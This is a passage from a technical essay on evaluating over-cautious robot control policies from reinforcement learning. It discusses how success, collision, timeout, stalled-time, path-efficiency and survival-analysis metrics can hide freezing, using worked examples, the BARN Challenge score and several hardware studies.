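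The argument depends on caution protecting a little against every hazard, and the measurements don't support that. The handicapped Laikago policies, for example, gained tolerance to delay but lost tolerance to loads and pushes. Without knowing which hazards the robot will face, nobody can tell whether such a margin makes it safer or less safe. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as it is for a running humanoid, a policy that stops more often may cause accidents.

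An unexplained slowdown that appears only on hardware is particularly suspect. It means the real robot differs from the simulated one in some way nobody has found. Accepting the slowdown leaves that difference uncorrected, and the same difference could make the robot overshoot somewhere else.

There is also usually a more honest way to get a margin. An operator can give a robot that follows speed commands a lower command, and a rule can lower it further near people. Everyone can see such a limit, test it, and remove it when the reason for it goes away. (This doesn't work for every robot. A drone that has learned to race may fly badly if something simply caps its speed.)

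Morgenstein and colleagues write that excessive randomization "has fallen out of practice" because it makes policies conservative, and that careful measurement of the robot has replaced it. They cite one earlier study for the conservatism and don't measure it themselves. Some humanoid teams still randomize heavily. Measuring the robot also can't entirely replace a safety margin, because conditions such as friction change.

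A reasonable compromise is to treat the two kinds of slowdown differently. If the policy learned the caution in simulation, the team knows which conditions it trained on and can keep the margin while measuring which of them occur in practice. The team can then reduce the margin in steps on the real robot, as the SPiDR researchers did with their pessimism setting, and go back a step if incidents occur. If the slowness came from the transfer, keeping the robot slow may still be sensible, but only as a precaution while the team looks for the fault.

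## How papers report the lost task success

Many papers leave out the figures needed to tell useful caution from needless caution. Papers on cautious robots usually report a success rate and a collision rate, and sometimes a speed. Some of these figures can look good even when the robot does little of its job.

### Two policies on a ten-metre course

Suppose two policies each attempt a 10 m course 20 times. Policy A reaches the end 18 times and collides twice, both times at 5 m. Policy B reaches the end four times and collides once, also at 5 m. In its other 15 trials, it stops after 1 m and stays there until the 60-second time limit. Both policies drive straight ahead at 1 m/s whenever they move.

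| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 20% |
| Collision rate | 10% | 5% |
| Timeout rate | 0% | 75% |
| Average speed in successful trials | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Average stalled time per trial | 0 s | 44 s |
| Collisions per 100 m travelled | 1.05 | 1.67 |
| Collisions per hour of operation | 38 | 3.8 |

B collided more often than A per metre travelled, although 95% of its trials ended without a collision, against 90% for A. A covered 190 m and B only 60 m. Per hour of operation, B looks ten times safer than A, because the 15 minutes it spent standing still count as safe driving.

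Three collisions are too few to show which policy is safer. If both collided equally often per metre, B would still have at least one of the three collisions 56% of the time. A team needs about 430 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% collision rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level. The gap in successes, 18 against 4, is too large to be due to chance.

### What the usual measures leave out

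A robot can keep its collision rate low by standing still. Standing still lowers its success rate, but so does crashing, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot got stuck or crashed. The timeout rate separates the two, although it depends on the time limit. The limit is 50 seconds in *SoNIC* (2024), a study of robots trained under constraints to move through crowds, and 125 seconds in *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that took a minute to arrive would time out in the first study but succeed in the second.

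Many papers average speed or travel time over successful trials only, as *SoNIC* does for travel time. By this measure A and B both take 10 seconds. The median over all trials, counting those where the robot never arrives as the slowest, is 10 seconds for A and "never" for B.

Averaging only over successful runs can also make a bold policy look better than it is. In simulation, a policy in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* rode a reconstructed mountain-bike trail in 42.7 seconds on average, but that average excludes the 11% of runs that failed. A policy trained with a lower minimum speed in its reward averaged 75.2 seconds and succeeded in every run.

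Measures of how considerately a robot behaves around people have a similar gap. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) computes them over successful trials only, because failed trials are often shorter and end abruptly, which distorts figures such as the smallest distance to a person. That is a good reason to exclude collisions, but timeouts are the longest trials, and excluding them hides a robot that blocked a corridor for a minute. *SoNIC* reports the share of time the robot intrudes on people's paths, averaged over all trials. This includes trials where the robot froze, but a robot stuck in a quiet corner then improves the average.

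Path-efficiency scores compare the distance travelled with the shortest possible distance. The most common one is success weighted by path length:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

$S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the shortest distance and $p_i$ is the distance the robot actually travelled. A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.20, so the score does penalize trials in which the robot never arrives. But it ignores time, so a robot that took ten minutes to travel a straight 10 m path would get a perfect score.

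*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends stalled time among its measures. It is the time during which the robot's speed stays within a given threshold. For time steps of length $\Delta t$ and a threshold $v_{\min}$,

$$\text{ST} = \sum_{t} \Delta t \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,|v_t| \le v_{\min}\,\big]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This measure detects freezing directly, but the result depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 m/s, a robot creeping at 0.06 m/s has no stalled time, although it needs almost three minutes for the 10 m course. A robot rocking back and forth in front of a doorway, as Pepper did, may also stay above the threshold for most of the time. And a robot that waits five seconds to let someone pass accumulates five seconds of stalled time for behaving well.

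Comparing the cost measured on hardware with the budget shows whether a robot trained under a constraint met it. If each collision adds 1 to the cost and the budget is 0.1 per trial, A and B both meet the constraint, with A using the whole budget and B using half. The comparison doesn't show that B completed less than a quarter as many trips as A.

### A score that penalizes slowness

The BARN Challenge, a yearly competition for robots in cluttered spaces, combines success and speed in one number. In *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024), the organisers give the score for environment $i$ as

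$$s_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{T^{*}_i}{\min\{\max(T_i,\, 2T^{*}_i),\; 8T^{*}_i\}} & \text{if the robot arrives without a collision} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T_i$ is the robot's travel time, and $T^{*}_i$ is the shortest possible time at its top speed of 2 m/s, which is 5 seconds on the 10 m course. A time below $2T^{*}_i$ counts as $2T^{*}_i$, and a time above $8T^{*}_i$ counts as $8T^{*}_i$. A robot that arrives within 10 seconds therefore scores 0.5, one that takes 20 seconds scores 0.25, and one that takes 40 seconds or more scores 0.125. Collisions and timeouts score zero.

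The speed part of the score has tended to stop mattering as robots improved. In the first version, described in *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022), the lower limit on the time was $4T^{*}_i$, so the highest possible score was 0.25, which a robot earned by averaging a quarter of its top speed. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023) reported that entrants had reached this ceiling. The organisers then raised it to 0.5 to encourage faster driving.

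Policies have since come close to the new ceiling too. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) presents a navigation policy that succeeded on 86.33% of 300 BARN maps and scored 0.4313, just below the 0.4317 it would have scored if every success had earned full marks. The policy it is compared with, DRL-DCLP, succeeded on 84.00% and scored 0.4200, the maximum for that success rate. *CeDR-Nav* acknowledges that the score mostly reflects whether the robot arrived.

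The two policies also failed in different ways, which the score does not show. CeDR-Nav collided in 3.00% of runs and DRL-DCLP in 6.67%. Another 10.67% of CeDR-Nav's runs and 9.33% of DRL-DCLP's failed some other way, presumably by timing out. CeDR-Nav therefore seems to have got stuck over three times as often as it collided.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare even on the same maps. Wang and colleagues listed DRL-DCLP at 71.5% success in BARN, 12.5 points below the figure in *CeDR-Nav*. Different speed or time limits could explain the gap.

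### Few collisions because the planner was not moving

The 2020 comparison in simulation shows how a low collision rate can come from freezing. Pérez-D'Arpino and her colleagues at Stanford ran a standard planner and a learned policy in the same layout with 4 to 16 simulated pedestrians. They had tuned the planner's settings for such layouts, so it was not a deliberately weak baseline.

| Pedestrians | Planner: success | Planner: collision | Planner: timeout | Learned policy: success | Learned policy: collision |
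|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.0% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 77.5% | 3.5% | 19.0% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 74.0% | 3.0% | 23.0% | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| 12 | 70.3% | 2.7% | 25.7% | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 16 | 62.0% | 2.7% | 35.0% | 80.5% | 19.5% |

As the crowd grew, the learned policy's collision rate rose almost tenfold, though it never timed out. The planner's collision rate hardly changed, but its timeouts rose fivefold. The researchers attribute the planner's few collisions to the fact that it wasn't moving.

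The planner's safety relative to the learned policy depends on what would have happened in the runs where it froze and timed out. With 16 pedestrians, 4.1% of the planner's other runs ended in a collision. If the frozen runs were no more dangerous than these, a planner that kept moving would have collided in about 4% of runs, far less often than the learned policy. If every frozen run would otherwise have ended in a collision, the rate would be 38%, about twice the learned policy's. The planner probably froze in the most crowded situations, so the true rate should be above 4%, but the data are not enough to narrow it further.

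Freezing may also have improved the planner's score on another safety measure, the distance the robot intrudes into a 10 cm zone around each pedestrian. With 16 pedestrians, the planner's average intrusion was under 1 cm and the learned policy's was 6.5 cm. The simulated pedestrians steered around the robot, and the measure is averaged over the trial, so a robot that stood still for two minutes could score well.

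The paper gives no travel times, so a successful run could have taken up to 125 seconds. It also notes that a real robot could have an extra sensor that stops it before impact. Such a sensor would turn some of the learned policy's collisions into stops, and perhaps timeouts.

### Distance before a fall

The paper on the trail-riding bicycle robot uses a measure that accounts for how far the robot got. The robot made 79 runs on a 969 m mountain-bike trail in Zurich over four days. The runs ended at very different distances, nearly always in a fall, but two ended with the robot balancing on the spot, which cyclists call a track-stand.

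The researchers analysed the distance the robot covered before falling with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. The estimated chance of getting past distance $x$ without a fall is

$$\hat{S}(x) = \prod_{x_i \le x}\left(1 - \frac{f_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $x_i$ is a distance at which at least one run ended in a fall, $f_i$ is the number of falls there, and $n_i$ is the number of runs still going just before it. A run that stops without falling is "censored". It counts in $n_i$ up to the point where it stopped and then drops out, so it never counts as a fall. The plot marks the two track-stands with plus signs, the usual symbol for censored runs.

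In the ten-metre example, censoring B's 15 stalls at 1 m leaves five runs that reach the 5 m mark, and one of them collides there. The estimated chance of covering the course without a collision is then 80% for B and 90% for A, the reverse of the order per trial. Two other ways of treating a stall answer different questions:

| Treatment of a stall | Policy A | Policy B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
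| Censored | 90% without collision | 80% without collision | How dangerous is the distance it travels? |
| Counted as a failure | 90% still going at 10 m | 20% still going at 10 m | How often does it do the job? |
| Counted as a separate outcome | 10% collide, 0% stall | 5% collide, 75% stall | How do its trials end? |

Censoring assumes that stalled runs would have ended in falls as often as the others if they had continued. This is probably false for a cautious robot, which tends to stop where the way ahead looks dangerous. The estimate is then too favourable, and the error grows with the number of stalls. With two stalls in 79 runs the error hardly matters, and those two may not have been freezes, since an operator can order the robot to hold a track-stand.

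The researchers' choice to measure distance rather than time also affects the estimate. If the horizontal axis were time, B's stalled runs would still count as ongoing at 5 seconds, when its one collision happened. The estimate would then be 95% again, because standing still would count as driving safely.

When the researchers sorted the failures by cause, they left out the two track-stands and the ten runs from a day when new foliage confused the robot's vision. Of the remaining 67 runs, 23 ended when the robot left the trail, 20 when a wheel slipped and 14 when it hit a narrow obstacle. The other 10 followed mapping errors, such as tall grass mapped as a wall. A four-legged robot might have stopped in front of that grass, and a study that counted only falls would then have recorded no failure.

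The paper's average speed of 3.26 m/s comes from six selected runs of 126 to 220 m each, which together covered the trail. The median run, excluding the day with the foliage problem, was about 74 m. The study also reports the other runs, so readers can see how favourable the selection was.

The researchers measured the loss from transfer only where the same policy had run on the same track in simulation and on the robot. On an indoor parkour track, the robot succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. If the real success rate were also 99%, 8 or fewer successes would occur only about once in 230 sets of 10 runs. On an indoor racing circuit, the average lap took 6.1 seconds in simulation and 6.85 seconds on the robot. The researchers did not count the gap between 9.8 m/s in simulation and 3.0 to 3.8 m/s outdoors as a transfer loss, because the simulated and outdoor speeds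 came from different policies.

### A certificate of safety that ignores usefulness

A robot can pass a rigorous safety test without being useful. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a test for deciding whether to replace a policy that already runs safely with a new one trained in simulation. The test doesn't require running the new policy on the real system first.

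The test uses recordings of the old policy at work. It weights each recorded cost by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions up to that moment:

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde{\pi}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\tilde{\pi}$ is the new one, and $a_i$ is the action taken in situation $s_i$. Suppose that in one situation the old policy turns sharply 10% of the time and the new one would 20% of the time. If the two policies are identical in every other situation, a collision after such a turn counts double.

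The test uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's average cost. It approves the policy only if that limit, plus an allowance for costs after the recordings end, is within the budget. The method divides the permitted risk of error among all future tests, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a chosen level, 10% in the experiments. Engineers can check the result after every batch of recordings without weakening this guarantee. A poor simulator slows approval but doesn't weaken the guarantee either. The guarantee does assume that the weights stay below a known bound.

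This test does not use the reward. In one of the benchmarks, a simulated runner incurs a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds 3.21 m/s, so a runner that stands still has a cost of zero, and a new policy that is slower than the old one can pass. The training step makes a large loss of reward less likely, because in Tangri and Calliess's example it maximizes simulated reward and keeps the new policy close to the old one. But nothing limits how much reward the policy loses after deployment.

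The test also favours policies that leave part of their budget unused. When costs vary a lot from trial to trial, halving the gap between a policy's cost and the budget roughly quadruples the recordings needed to approve it. A policy that used its full budget would almost never pass.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu only in simulation, with a second simulated environment standing in for the real one. They reported both reward and cost over 20 training runs. Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the two other safe methods, a difference that a chart of safety violations alone would not have shown. One of those methods, the older HCPI, was safe largely because it barely changed its starting policy.

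Tangri and Calliess note that earlier tests are based on the same kind of reasoning about reward, and that a new policy passes them only if its estimated return is above a threshold. Engineers could require a new policy to pass both kinds of test, although this would probably take more recordings.

### What the hardware studies report

The table covers the main hardware studies of cautious or hesitant robots from the earlier sections, plus the bicycle. "No budget" means the robot's training had no cost limit to compare with.

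| Robot | Hardware trials | Stalls or timeouts | Speed or time | Same policy in simulation | Cost against budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal at a high step | 7 or 8 per percentage | refusals counted | no | on other terrain | no budget |
| Laikago quadruped | not given | no | top speed | yes | no budget |
| One-eighth-scale race car | 20 laps per policy | no | lap time | partly | no budget |
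| Racing quadcopters | 3 flights per policy and drone | no | speed and gates passed | yes, every flight | no budget |
| Go1 with a cost budget | 30 per controller | not separately | yes | on other courses | collisions only |
| SPiDR's race car | 5 | no | reward instead | yes | yes |
| SPiDR's Go1 | 10 | no | reward instead | yes | yes |
| Pepper among people | 3 rounds of a patrol | described, not counted | no | similar policies | no budget |
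| Wheeled robots in offices, 2019 and 2021 | 1 per route | no | time and distance | not on these routes | no budget |
| FlashNav's four robots | 5 per robot | none in these trials | no | on other courses | no budget |
| LEAP hand with SCORE | 8 to 24 per task | no | steps to success | yes | no budget |
| Franka arm trained to refuse | 100 per instruction and model | no | no | no | no budget |
| Trail-riding bicycle | 79 outdoors | two standstills | yes | indoors only | no budget |

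Only the two SPiDR experiments compare a measured cost with its budget, and neither counts stalls. Only the ANYmal and bicycle studies count robots that stopped or refused. Apart from the refusal-trained arm, every study ran far fewer than the several hundred trials per policy needed to detect a modest difference in collision rates.

### Measured and asserted over-conservatism

To measure over-conservatism, researchers have to compare a cautious policy with a less cautious one and show both how much performance it loses and how much safety it gains. The Laikago, quadcopter and Go1 studies come closest. Each compares at least two policies on one robot and gives a speed for each, although the Go1's exact speed losses come from simulation. Pérez-D'Arpino and her colleagues also measured their planner's freezing, but only in simulation.

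These comparisons usually come from people with a stake in the result. The Go1 team trained the slow baseline themselves, to show that their own system was better. A baseline can look over-cautious because researchers spent less time tuning it. The three settings of the speed reward in the Go1 study partly address this concern, since the fastest version of the baseline was still slower than the slowest version of the new system.

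Other papers, including those of Zhu and colleagues and Morgenstein and colleagues, only assert the problem. The bicycle paper says that reward settings from earlier work on the same robot led to "slightly conservative behaviors" that failed on its parkour track, but it gives no speeds or success rates for them. The claim may well be right, though it doesn't show whether those settings made the robot too slow or just bad at jumping.

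"Conservative" also has a statistical meaning. Tangri and Calliess call some earlier safety tests conservative, meaning that the tests need more evidence than their stated error rate requires. Such a test can keep a slow policy in service by rejecting its faster replacement, even if neither policy is overly cautious.

A claim that a method is not over-conservative needs the same evidence, and SPiDR's walking tests on the Go1 were probably too slow to provide it.

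### The figures a reader needs

To judge a cautious policy, a reader needs results for that policy and for a less cautious one, each in simulation and on the robot. Five figures are enough for each of the four combinations:

- the number of successes
- the number of collisions or falls
- the number of stalls
- the total distance travelled
- the median time to the goal over all trials, with trials that never arrive ranked last

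Together they show how much performance the robot lost to caution and whether it lost it in training or in transfer. For a policy trained under a constraint, the reader also needs the measured cost and the budget. In the ten-metre example, the five figures are 18, 2, 0, 190 m and 10 seconds for policy A, and 4, 1, 15, 60 m and "never" for policy B.
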